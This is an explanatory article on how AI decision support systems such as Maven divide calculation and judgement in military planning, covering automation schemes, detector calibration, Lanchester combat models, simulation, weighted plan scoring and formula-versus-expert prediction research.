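# AI calculation and human judgement in military decision support systems

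## Decision support systems, military planning and ways of dividing the work

A decision support system is software that gathers data and gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. Hospitals and armed forces both use such systems. Military headquarters need to know where their own units and the enemy's are, how much fuel and ammunition remains, and what losses a proposed attack is likely to bring. The idea is about fifty years old. Programs of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, according to a survey of military uses of AI in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Developers now train much of the software on large bodies of data instead of writing its rules by hand. One component may recognise tanks in drone video while another sorts intercepted radio traffic and a language model drafts the morning briefing.

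No single definition of the AI-enabled kind has won general acceptance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a July report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define it by six functions:

- Ingest: the software takes in sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply returns, orders and even social media posts, and links them in one continuously updated store.
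- Generate: from that store it produces information to suit a particular user. A logistics planner sees which units will probably run short of ammunition and how to resupply them; an air defender sees which aircraft might be a threat and who could intercept them.
- Enable: users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- Automate: once someone has decided, the software writes and sends the correctly formatted messages and orders.
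- Share: it passes the common picture to other authorised users, leaving out what they may not see.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype a set of coordinates.

Most of the argument about human judgement concerns "generate", which produces the estimates and recommendations. "Automate" and "interface" matter because they shorten the path from a decision to its effect. In the US Army's version of the system this report discusses most often, a person approves a target and the software then sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit.

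That approval separates a decision support system from an autonomous weapon, which the US Defense Department defines as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some equipment can advise or act, depending on a setting. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, contained expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from specialists), and operators could set them to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Wood and colleagues still treat the two categories separately because a criticism of one often doesn't apply to the other. Autonomous weapons raise the worry that nobody will be able to step in. Someone using decision support can always step in, at least formally, so the worry is how meaningful that person's decision is when software has selected what they see.

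### How far the systems are in use

The US military's main AI-enabled decision support system is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery, maps and other feeds. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, developed the system and that the government owns it. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a large Army headquarters, first tested it in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well. Two years later, the corps had made the system central to its targeting.

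In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, said Maven had 20,000 active users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people were using it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, and linked the increase to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary had ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, a formally established acquisition programme, by the end of the fiscal year. A licence that took effect on 1 October gave access to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. In late November, Harper reported that the Coast Guard was also pursuing Maven (2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

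Maven's uses have widened along with its user base. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to an official count reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Among other countries, Ukraine has Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with systems of its own.

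These user counts come from officials who want the system to spread, and they include both the sergeant who opens a map once a week and the planner who bases an attack on the system's recommendations. The Marine Corps has published a narrower figure of about 5,500 Marines who used Maven in the month before an August training summit. The best-known claim for the system, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat, also calls for caution. It holds that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq War of 2003. That is a striking saving in labour, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the smaller group chose targets as well.

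### What staffs calculate and what they interpret

Targeting is only one part of a headquarters' work. Before an operation, the commander's staff draws up a plan. In the US Army, the staff follows the seven-step military decision-making process, which the Army's staff guide of December 2020, *ATP 5-0.2-1*, describes in detail. The first step is receiving a mission from a higher headquarters. Each of the other six combines quantification and interpretation. Quantification is turning data into numbers that bear on a decision, such as a probability, a force ratio or a plan's score. Interpretation is deciding what a number refers to, whether it applies to the case at hand, and how much it should count.

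Mission analysis comes first. Distances, march times, stocks and available forces can be calculated if the reports from units are accurate. The staff must also interpret the order to identify which tasks it states, which it implies and which are essential, and then write a mission statement giving who, what, when, where and why. According to the guide, who, when and where are straightforward, while the task and its purpose are harder to write. In one of its examples, a parachute battalion must seize an airport within three hours of the start so that follow-on forces can land there. If the battalion took the airport on time but wrecked the runway, it would complete the task without achieving its purpose, and a measure that recorded only the time of capture would still count the mission as a success.

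In this step the commander also states an intent, usually three to five sentences on the purpose, key tasks and end state, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. At brigade level and below, commanders write it themselves. In larger headquarters the staff may draft it for the commander to edit, a practice that predates language models.

The staff next develops courses of action, the candidate plans it compares before the commander chooses one. Planners start by comparing the two sides' combat power. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) found no formal method for this in US doctrine of the time, although it looks like the most numerical part of the process. Planners were to make a rough estimate of force ratios and rely largely on judgement for the rest. Counting units can also mislead. As Military History Online's *Mastering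 the Correlation of Forces* points out, three infantry battalions attacking one armoured battalion meet the familiar three-to-one threshold, although the armoured battalion has far more firepower, protection and mobility. Each candidate plan must then be shown to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable from the others. Feasibility is largely a matter of calculating time, fuel and distance, while acceptability depends on what the commander would give up for the objective.

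In wargaming, staff officers play through each course of action, move by move, against the enemy's likely responses. Software can calculate how long a column takes to reach a river and how much ammunition it uses on the way, and with a combat model it can estimate losses. A person or program still has to choose the enemy's moves. An April 2025 report from CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will act. There are no accurate models of human behaviour in war and little direct data on it, and questions such as what the enemy will do remain partly uncertain however much information comes in.

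Numbers are most visible when the staff compares plans. It scores each one against criteria that the commander approved before anyone preferred a particular plan. Every criterion needs a definition, a unit, a benchmark and a rule for whether higher or lower is better. The guide's sample table sets benchmarks of 136 casualties, where fewer is better, and three hours for the enemy to reach a certain line on the map, where longer is better. Suppose one plan would result in 120 casualties and delay the enemy for two hours, while another would result in 150 casualties and a four-hour delay. Each plan has one advantage and one disadvantage, so their ranking depends on the weight given to each criterion. A program can apply any set of weights instantly, but the weights should reflect the judgement of the decision maker or acknowledged experts. The benchmarks often reflect such judgement too, and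 may come from personal experience or a past success.

A well-built matrix can also be an empty exercise if only one of the plans it compares is a serious option, and scoring the plans faster does not fix this. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the process, describes staffs that habitually produce the one plan they were told to produce, along with "two throwaways".

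Approval belongs to the commander, who chooses a course of action, changes it or sends the staff back to work. The staff can estimate the remaining risk, but accepting that risk is a separate decision.

The case for automation is strongest in the last stage of planning, when the orders are written. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour routine by which US commands plan a day of air missions. In its closing stage, planners spend about six hours turning an agreed plan into detailed orders with callsigns, radio frequencies and refuelling times. They propose that software draft these orders, since the formats are rigid and the details tedious. They are more cautious about an earlier stage, matching weapons and aircraft to targets, where they would have software assemble the information and leave the planning judgement to people. Even a flawless order can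 pass a misreading of the mission on to every squadron. The staff guide's test of a plan is whether it "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events", which checks of format and arithmetic can't establish.

### Schemes for dividing the work

Engineers and psychologists have tried for decades to find a rule for assigning tasks to people or machines. The best-known attempt appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. The report listed what people and machines each did better at the time.

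| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
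| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The idea that machines should quantify and people interpret descends from the list, but much of the list's human column is now out of date. Computers store and search far more information than any staff officer can remember, and they pick out vehicles in imagery at a scale no team of analysts could match. Machine learning is also a form of induction, since it generalises from examples. Improvisation and judgement have the best claim to remain in the human column, although judgement is the least clearly defined entry. A division of work based on what machines cannot do must be revised whenever they become able to do it.

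In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage has its own level of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does. For decisions they used a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the option before carrying it out. At level 10 it acts without asking and ignores the person.

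Under this scheme, Maven has no single level of automation. Acquisition is heavily automated, analysis is becoming so, and passing fire orders once a human approves them is at about level 5. Designers using the scheme should choose levels by looking first at the effect on the person (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Where errors would be grave, the scheme calls for only modest automation of the decision itself, even if gathering and sorting information is highly automated.

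This advice is close to current military policy, but it has a weakness. Suppose software narrows four thousand buildings to forty, and a person then chooses freely among the forty. The decision stage counts as having little automation, even though the software has already determined most of the outcome at the previous stage.

Both schemes can also lead designers to treat a job as a set of separate tasks, some of which can be given to a machine without changing the rest. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge challenged that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, typically watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But people are poor at watching a process in which little happens, and their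 skill at running it fades when they no longer do so. They also lose the detailed sense of its current state that they got from controlling it directly, so when something unusual goes wrong, they take over knowing less about the process than when they ran it themselves.

One of her points applies directly to staff work. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more variables, the person cannot check in real time whether it is applying its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which requires a good independent sense of what an acceptable result would be. Sidney Dekker and David Woods took the objection further in 2002, arguing that handing a task to a machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones the designers did not foresee.

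Bainbridge drew her conclusions from case material and earlier laboratory findings on attention and skill, so applying them to military headquarters requires an inference, though it seems a fair one. Officers who compile a picture of the enemy by hand learn which reports conflict and which are two days old, while those who receive a finished picture have to find this out another way and may not think to look. Planners are worse off than her plant operators in one respect, because a failing chemical process eventually sets off an alarm, but a wrong estimate of enemy strength can look exactly like a right one until the battle. This helps explain why automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong machine advice or miss what the machine did not flag, is so prominent in writing on these systems.

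### The proposal that machines quantify and people interpret

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College study published in August, Pfaff (2026) writes that AI systems "compute, predict, classify, and perform pattern matching", while humans understand, judge, prioritise and accept responsibility. He supports this split with the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which he assigns to machines, and mysteries, for which commanders remain responsible. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle type, has a right answer that more data and processing power can help find. A mystery, such as an enemy's intent or a possible deception, may have no answer that anyone could recognise as correct at the time.

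Pfaff's main thesis is that decision support systems redistribute thinking across people, models, displays and procedures as well as speeding it up, which makes it harder to separate machine calculation from human judgement. He watched the XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting for four years, and he describes staffs that spend less time assembling a picture of the situation and more time testing what it means and deciding how much risk to take. On his account, people gain time for interpretation, but they interpret material that a machine has already sorted. Pfaff warns that the result can mislead if the model is brittle, the data are biased or the staff treats a probability as a certainty.

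His hypothetical opening illustration shows how the roles overlap. A model flags a group of armoured vehicles because their spacing fits neither defence nor attack. Soldiers guess that the formation is a feint or is shielding something valuable, such as air defences, and they adjust the model to look for supporting signs. Without being prompted, the model searches earlier reports for a precedent, and as evidence arrives it refines its analysis of the enemy's intent, which is the standard example of a mystery.

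The study is a conceptual argument and does not test whether staffs who work this way make better decisions. It identifies a practical difference between checking a calculation and checking an interpretation. When a model labels an object a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. But when a model drafts a course of action, there is nothing yet to compare it with. Even the outcome of the battle may not show whether the plan was good, since the best available plan may fail and one based on a spurious correlation may succeed.

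## How a planning system turns data into numbers

Several calculations lie between a detector that labels an object a tank and a program that recommends a plan, and each uses the results of the one before. Keeping artillery supplied with ammunition involves nearly all of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose it as a case study because Maven has helped the US Army fire faster, which uses up ammunition sooner. Staffs forecast how much ammunition the guns will need, check how much is available, order the shortfall and plan its delivery. Maven already holds the target lists for the forecast. Automating the rest of the process is a proposal, though parts of it may be in development.

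At each stage people shape the result, often before any data arrive.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | The human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Images and other sensor readings | A label with a confidence score | The score at which a detection goes on the map |
| Fusion | Detections, sightings, reports from units | One position and status for each unit | When two reports describe the same thing, and how long an old one counts |
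| Forecast | Stocks, firing rates, planned targets | The time at which each unit runs short | The reserve to keep, and how much damage each target calls for |
| Simulation | Forces, routes, a model of combat | Likely losses and a chance of success | The model, and what the enemy does in it |
| Ranking | Each plan's scores on several criteria | An order of preference | The weight of each criterion |

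### Detection scores and calibration

A detector takes an image and returns a label with a score between 0 and 1, such as "rocket launcher, 0.9". Someone has to set the threshold above which a detection goes on the map. Lowering it produces more false alarms, and raising it leaves out more real launchers. Which error is worse depends on what the staff will do with the map.

Users can treat the score as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. To check this, testers collect detections for which they know the right answer, group them by score and count how many in each group were correct. Of those scored around 0.9, about 90% should be right. A well-calibrated detector can still be uninformative. If three in ten vehicles in an area are tanks, a program that gives every vehicle a 0.3 chance of being one is perfectly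 calibrated but can't help users tell tanks from other vehicles. Still, a mediocre detector with well-calibrated scores at least shows users which detections to doubt.

A US Air Force test in 2021 became the standard military example of bad calibration. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the account of Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was correct about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, a failure Simpson blamed on the training data.

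The evidence is one official's description of one experimental program, and because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, it doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although it came from a test with an unfamiliar sensor, not from operations. Still, such a gap would distort a supply plan. If software flags 40 launchers, each with a score of 0.9, the staff expects about 36 of them to be real. At 25% accuracy only ten are, and the ammunition order includes rounds for 26 launchers that don't exist.

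In newer Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, that fell below 30%. These figures may be out of date, and they don't show whether Maven's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which an operator would need to know. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing this July, still call the confidence estimates of AI classifiers "often dubious". They add that militaries generally lack tools to warn operators automatically when an output is likely to be wrong.

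Engineers can correct a detector's scores by comparing them with known answers, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in the comparison. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from unusual angles are much harder to get. Developers therefore increasingly generate artificial ones, which may or may not resemble what the sensor will record.

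### Combining reports into one picture

The next stage, fusion, combines the reports on each unit into one map symbol. Suppose a drone spots a launcher, and twenty minutes later a radar picks up a launcher six kilometres away. The first launcher could have driven there at 20 kilometres an hour. Software needs a rule for deciding whether the map should show one launcher or two, and the rule affects how much ammunition the staff sets aside.

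The system must also account for whether reports are independent. Suppose a wood has an even chance of hiding an enemy battery, and either of two reports alone would raise that chance to 80%. Together they raise it to about 94% if they come from separate sources, but only to 80% if both come from the same drone video. A program without a record of where its reports came from can therefore count the same evidence twice and give too high a probability.

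Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that information about a headquarters' own side is hard to get. Over two decades the US military has become much better at sharing surveillance data and the positions of its units, but it has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, trucks, drivers and spare parts. Much of that information stays with individual companies and depots, in spreadsheets and slides. Separate copies of the same data also become inconsistent. If one command adds a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's copy, the second may still attack it.

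A shared, continuously updated data store would remove that danger, which is one of the best arguments for these systems. But it would also send any mistaken entry to everyone at once. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may check less if they assume the software "already cross-checks everything".

### Forecasting supply and readiness

The main input for ammunition planning is the LOGSTAT, a report in which each unit gives its stocks, its rate of consumption and its expected needs for the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Army is developing software meant to make them faster and more reliable.

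The arithmetic is simple, but even a correct calculation gives a wrong answer when the data are out of date. Suppose a battery's 6 a.m. report lists 400 rounds, the battery fires 30 an hour, and its commander wants to keep 100 in reserve. It will reach the reserve at 4 p.m., so a convoy due at 2 p.m. will arrive in time. But if the soldiers counted the rounds at midnight and the battery has been firing since, it will reach its reserve at 10 a.m. and fire its last round at 1.20 p.m., forty minutes before the convoy arrives. When a report is missing, the program must either leave a blank or fill the gap with the last known figure, an average or a zero. If it fills the gap, a planner looking at the complete table may never learn which of these it used.

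Future demand also depends on the targets. The number of weapons needed for a building depends on whether the commander wants to put it out of use temporarily or permanently, or to destroy what is inside. A forecast that lists only "six rounds" doesn't show which of these the commander chose.

Readiness figures can also leave out information that planners need. In one example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target calls for four missiles of a type that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable F-35s, each able to carry two missiles. The mission appears possible, but unless the data store includes the pilots' qualifications, someone still has to phone the squadron to check them.

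With good data, Maven could always have a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to review and send. With a live map of roads, obstacles and threats, it could also plan the deliveries. Parcel companies solve very similar scheduling problems every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce a delivery plan in minutes. But military deliveries can come under fire, so the plan also depends on another estimate, the danger on each road, and someone must decide how many hours' delay a safer road is worth.

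### Lanchester's square law

Ammunition use also depends on how the fighting goes, so a planner needs some estimate of losses on both sides. Many combat models calculate these with equations that the British engineer F. W. Lanchester published in 1916. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers, and let b and r be the rates at which one Blue and one Red soldier put enemies out of action. If everyone can aim at any enemy, then

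dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by rR makes both right-hand sides −brBR. Subtracting one equation from the other then leaves zero on the right, so bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. This is called the square law because it squares the size of each force. It does not square effectiveness, so doubling a force strengthens it as much as making each soldier four times as effective.

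If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 800 equally effective Red soldiers until Red has nobody left, B² = 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, so 600 Blue remain. If each Red soldier is 1.5 times as effective as a Blue one, B² = 1,000,000 − 960,000 = 40,000, and only 200 remain. At 1.6 times, Blue loses its whole force and about 122 Red remain. The two sides are evenly matched at 1.5625, the square of 1,000/800. Raising Red's relative effectiveness from 1.5 to 1.6, a change of less than 7%, is therefore enough to reverse the result, and it is hard to believe that any staff knows the relative effectiveness of two armies that precisely.

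The choice of equation matters as much. Lanchester also proposed a linear law, in which bB − rR stays constant, for a series of duels or for fire spread over an area. If Red is again 1.5 times as effective, the linear law predicts that Red wins the battle, whereas the square law predicts that Blue does.

Both laws leave out terrain, surprise, morale, weather and supply. In their basic form, rates of loss never change, no reinforcements arrive and neither side retreats, although real armies usually stop fighting long before the last soldier falls. *Combat Models and Historical Data*, a 1966 study of the US Civil War, found both support for simple equations of this sort and problems with them. In its model, the chance of winning depended entirely on each side's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its force.

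The square law's best historical result comes from the US capture of the Pacific island of Iwo Jima in 1945. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel fitted the law to daily American figures and judged the match by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the work by computer. The square law achieved an R² of 0.994, where 1 means that a model accounts for all the variation in the data. The linear law scored 0.90, but a wide range of other formulas scored above 0.99, so the result does not single out the square law. Stymfal compared the curves with the number of American troops still in action, a total that hides much of the day-to-day variation, and the daily Japanese figures came from the model itself. He also calculated the American loss rate for each day. The law assumes that this rate is constant, but it varied greatly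 and tended to fall.

Results from larger land battles are much worse. Three analysts studied the German Ardennes offensive of 1944–45 and disagreed. One read the data as support for the linear law and another as support for a mixture of laws, while Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that many versions fitted about equally well and none fitted very well. They concluded that, with suitable coefficients, the choice of basic law makes little difference. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on the institute's own data sets, and none of the tests established the square law. Several of them reuse the same battles, so the count overstates the range of evidence.

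The 1943 tank battle of Kursk suggests that the laws don't account for the kind of fighting involved. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews an analysis of the battle in which the square law had an R² of just 0.289. Splitting the battle into phases, such as attacking prepared defences or withdrawing, raised the fit of all the laws to about 0.8. But a model that used only the average losses in each phase fitted just as well, so the equations added almost nothing once the analysts knew the kind of fighting in each phase.

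Pincombe and colleagues also found that when the Soviets had more soldiers relative to the Germans, they suffered relatively more losses, the reverse of what the square law predicts. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected the worst fighting, though Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole result. Their most useful finding for a supply officer is that, from the fourth day of the battle to the fourteenth, the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans used was unrelated to the number of German soldiers. But that tonnage multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers correlated closely with Soviet losses, at 0.89. This evidence comes from one army in one battle, but it is a reason to be wary of forecasting ammunition use from headcounts.

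The square law is still useful for showing how strongly a result depends on its inputs, but it has a poor record of forecasting losses.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Planners rarely know inputs such as r and b exactly. Monte Carlo simulation therefore runs a model many times, drawing the uncertain values at random for each run, and counts the results. Its output is a frequency, such as "Blue wins in 70% of runs", instead of a single outcome, such as "200 Blue survive". More detailed simulators also draw random numbers within a run, for instance to decide whether each missile hits.

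The percentage depends on the range from which the program draws, and that range reflects someone's view of what is plausible. If Red's relative effectiveness in the battle above is equally likely to take any value between 1.0 and 1.6, Blue wins about 94% of the time. Widening the range to between 1.0 and 2.0, with the same forces and equations, reduces that to about 56%.

A second source of error is the limited number of runs. If a plan succeeds in 86 of 100 runs, chance alone gives that figure a margin of about seven percentage points either way, and halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Extra runs do not correct a badly chosen range or a wrong model of combat. A million runs of the square law would give a very precise result, but it could still be wrong if the square law does not hold.

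### Ranking plans by weighted score

Staffs usually combine a plan's scores on several criteria by multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a staff compares two ways of getting ammunition to the guns. Plan A takes the direct road, while Plan B takes a longer route at night and delivers slightly more.

| | Speed | Safety | Supply | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
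|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Plan B | 5 | 8 | 7 | 6.3 | 6.9 |

With more weight on speed than on safety, A wins by 0.6. If those two weights are swapped, B wins by 1.0. If supply keeps its weight of 0.2, B overtakes A when the weight on speed falls below 0.425. A display that showed this crossing point would be more useful than one that showed only the winner, because a commander may have a clear view on whether speed matters much more than safety but no view on whether the weight on speed should be 0.4 or 0.5.

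Automated planners use the same kind of formula. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) score simulated air strikes with a weight of 0.40 on the share of the target value destroyed and 0.35 on the share of crewed aircraft that survive. Smaller weights cover exposure to air defences, lost decoys, fuel and timing. Bagci and colleagues describe the weights as "a modeling choice". In a force of four crewed aircraft, losing one lowers the score by 0.0875, as much as leaving about 22% of the target value undestroyed.

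A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a very low score on another. If that is unacceptable, a planner can set a constraint, a limit that a plan must meet however well it scores on speed or destruction. Bagci and colleagues set three: at least 90% of crewed aircraft must survive, those that return must have at least 15% of their fuel left, and none may enter closed airspace. Each of their missions involves four or six crewed aircraft, so losing even one breaks the first constraint.

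### Systems that generate plans and then check them

Language models can write a plausible plan quickly, but they make mistakes with ranges, timings and ammunition. Several recent designs therefore pair a program that proposes plans with one that tests them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) presents a design that matches AI methods to every step of military planning. It also notes that few evaluations of complete systems are public because of secrecy. Two papers from 2026 do give results, both from simulated air strikes.

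*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chains several language-model agents together. One looks for routes, a second estimates each route's losses, duration and chance of success, and a third writes a timed list of actions for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker looks for violations, such as firing more missiles than an aircraft carries, and returns any faulty plan for repair. A simulator then runs the plan, by default 100 times, against an opponent that uses another language model to predict where the aircraft will go. The final score is a weighted combination of success, cost and deviation from the planned path.

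Against a simpler opponent without that predictive model, the full chain succeeded in 86% of runs and lost 1.33 aircraft on average. A single language model that wrote the plan in one step succeeded in 72% and lost 2.28. Breaking up the task did not always help. Without the route-finding agent, the chain succeeded in 65% of runs, fewer than the one-step plan. In a separate comparison against the predictive opponent, the full chain succeeded in 61% of runs. The best general-purpose model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 49%, and the worst in about 3%.

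Huang and colleagues also ran seven plans against three versions of the opponent. These are the success rates for three of the seven:

| Plan | No predictive model | Standard predictive model | Predictive model trained to give priority to bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 53% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% | 53% |
| 7 | 78% | 80% | 73% |

Each of the three plans has the highest success rate of all seven against one version of the opponent, so staffs that each saw only one column would reasonably choose different plans. Plan 1 looks much better in the middle column, even though the opponent there is more sophisticated. Huang and colleagues suggest that decoys misled that opponent.

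Huang and colleagues also compared how human experts, a simulator and a language model ranked seven plans. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that the top two plans were swapped. The language model, which judged the plans from their text, made larger errors. Huang and colleagues conclude that experts can't fully replace simulation, but they compared only seven plans and treated the simulator's ranking as correct. Plan 7 is last in that ranking, where it is described as failing under concentrated fire, yet it has the highest success rate against the strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Their simulated battles are two-dimensional and last at most 20 seconds, and the attackers follow their plan without adapting.

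Bagci and colleagues ask how often a recommended plan will break one of its limits. Their planner learns by trial and error in a commercial wargame, Command: Modern Operations, and is not a language model. It builds each plan from six choices, such as the routes, the weapons and when to attack the air defences. These choices combine into 8,640 possible plans, including standing down.

Each trained planner was tested on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios. The planner with no constraints earned the highest scores but broke a limit in 44% of its missions. Most of those violations were flights through closed airspace, which the scoring formula did not cover. Other versions had to keep the average rate of violations at or below 5%. Two of them met this requirement overall, with rates of 3.4% and 3.9%, but broke limits in 17% and 19.5% of missions in one scenario. For a crew flying that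 scenario, the overall rate would understate the risk of a violation.

Bagci and colleagues propose a version that chooses only from plans that pass a risk screen. Five classifiers estimate the chance that a plan will break a limit, and the plan passes only if the highest estimate is 5% or less. The designers then calibrate the screen by checking those estimates against simulated missions. In one case, 21 of 400 missions (5.3%) broke a limit under the 5% cut-off, and calibration lowered the cut-off to 1.3%. In the final tests, the screened planner's recommendations broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 missions, and the rate was at most 2.5% in every scenario.

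Demonstrating that a plan is safe takes many trials. A plan that breaks a limit 5% of the time has about a 4.8% chance of completing 59 missions without a violation (0.95^59). A planner therefore needs 59 clean runs to establish with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 5%. The screened planner often failed to reach that number. In two scenarios it usually recommended standing down, although other versions had found plans that were both safe and effective. "No acceptable plan exists" and "no plan has passed the screen yet" can look identical on a display, but more simulation might change the second result. The screened planner also once approved a plan that broke no limits in 200 missions but destroyed no targets.

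These figures come from fictional scenarios in a single simulator, with three training runs for each method, and no planning staff took part. The checks also cover only the limits that someone wrote down. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that machine-drafted plans in a US Air Force trial contained subtler errors, such as not accounting for which kind of sensor works in particular weather. A checker would catch that mistake only if its rules linked sensors to weather and it had a current forecast.

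## When formulas judge better than experts, and whether combining the two helps

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for almost a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. If the same holds for military planning, an officer who is free to change a calculated answer will often make it worse. The reason to have an officer check the machine's output and make the final decision is that an experienced one might well notice a problem, such as a plan's reliance on a sensor that fails in bad weather.

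### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, pointed towards success or failure on parole. Every factor had the same weight. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

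For his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods. In clinical prediction an expert thinks over the facts and forms an opinion, whereas in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did as well as the experts or better in every study. In one study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale identified in advance 85% of the 139 patients who did not improve, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 49%. Many of the items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so the scale and the psychiatrists drew on much the same expertise and differed mainly in how they combined the information.

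William Grove and four colleagues published a much larger analysis in 2000, covering 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, the formula was better in 63 studies, the experts were better in eight, and the two were roughly level in the remaining 65. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more. Neither training nor experience made much difference, and the eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it costs less to use. That is reasonable for a clinic, but a headquarters may have other reasons to prefer a person when accuracy is equal. None of this research tested battle plans, though predicting what people will do is also one of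 the hardest parts of planning a battle.

The formulas do not even need good weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) brought together five studies that compared human judges with several kinds of weighted sum. For one kind, researchers found the weights that best reproduced a judge's own answers, then used the formula in place of the judge. Another kind used random weights, fixing in advance only whether each factor raised or lowered the total. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome, where 1 would be perfect.

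| What they predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
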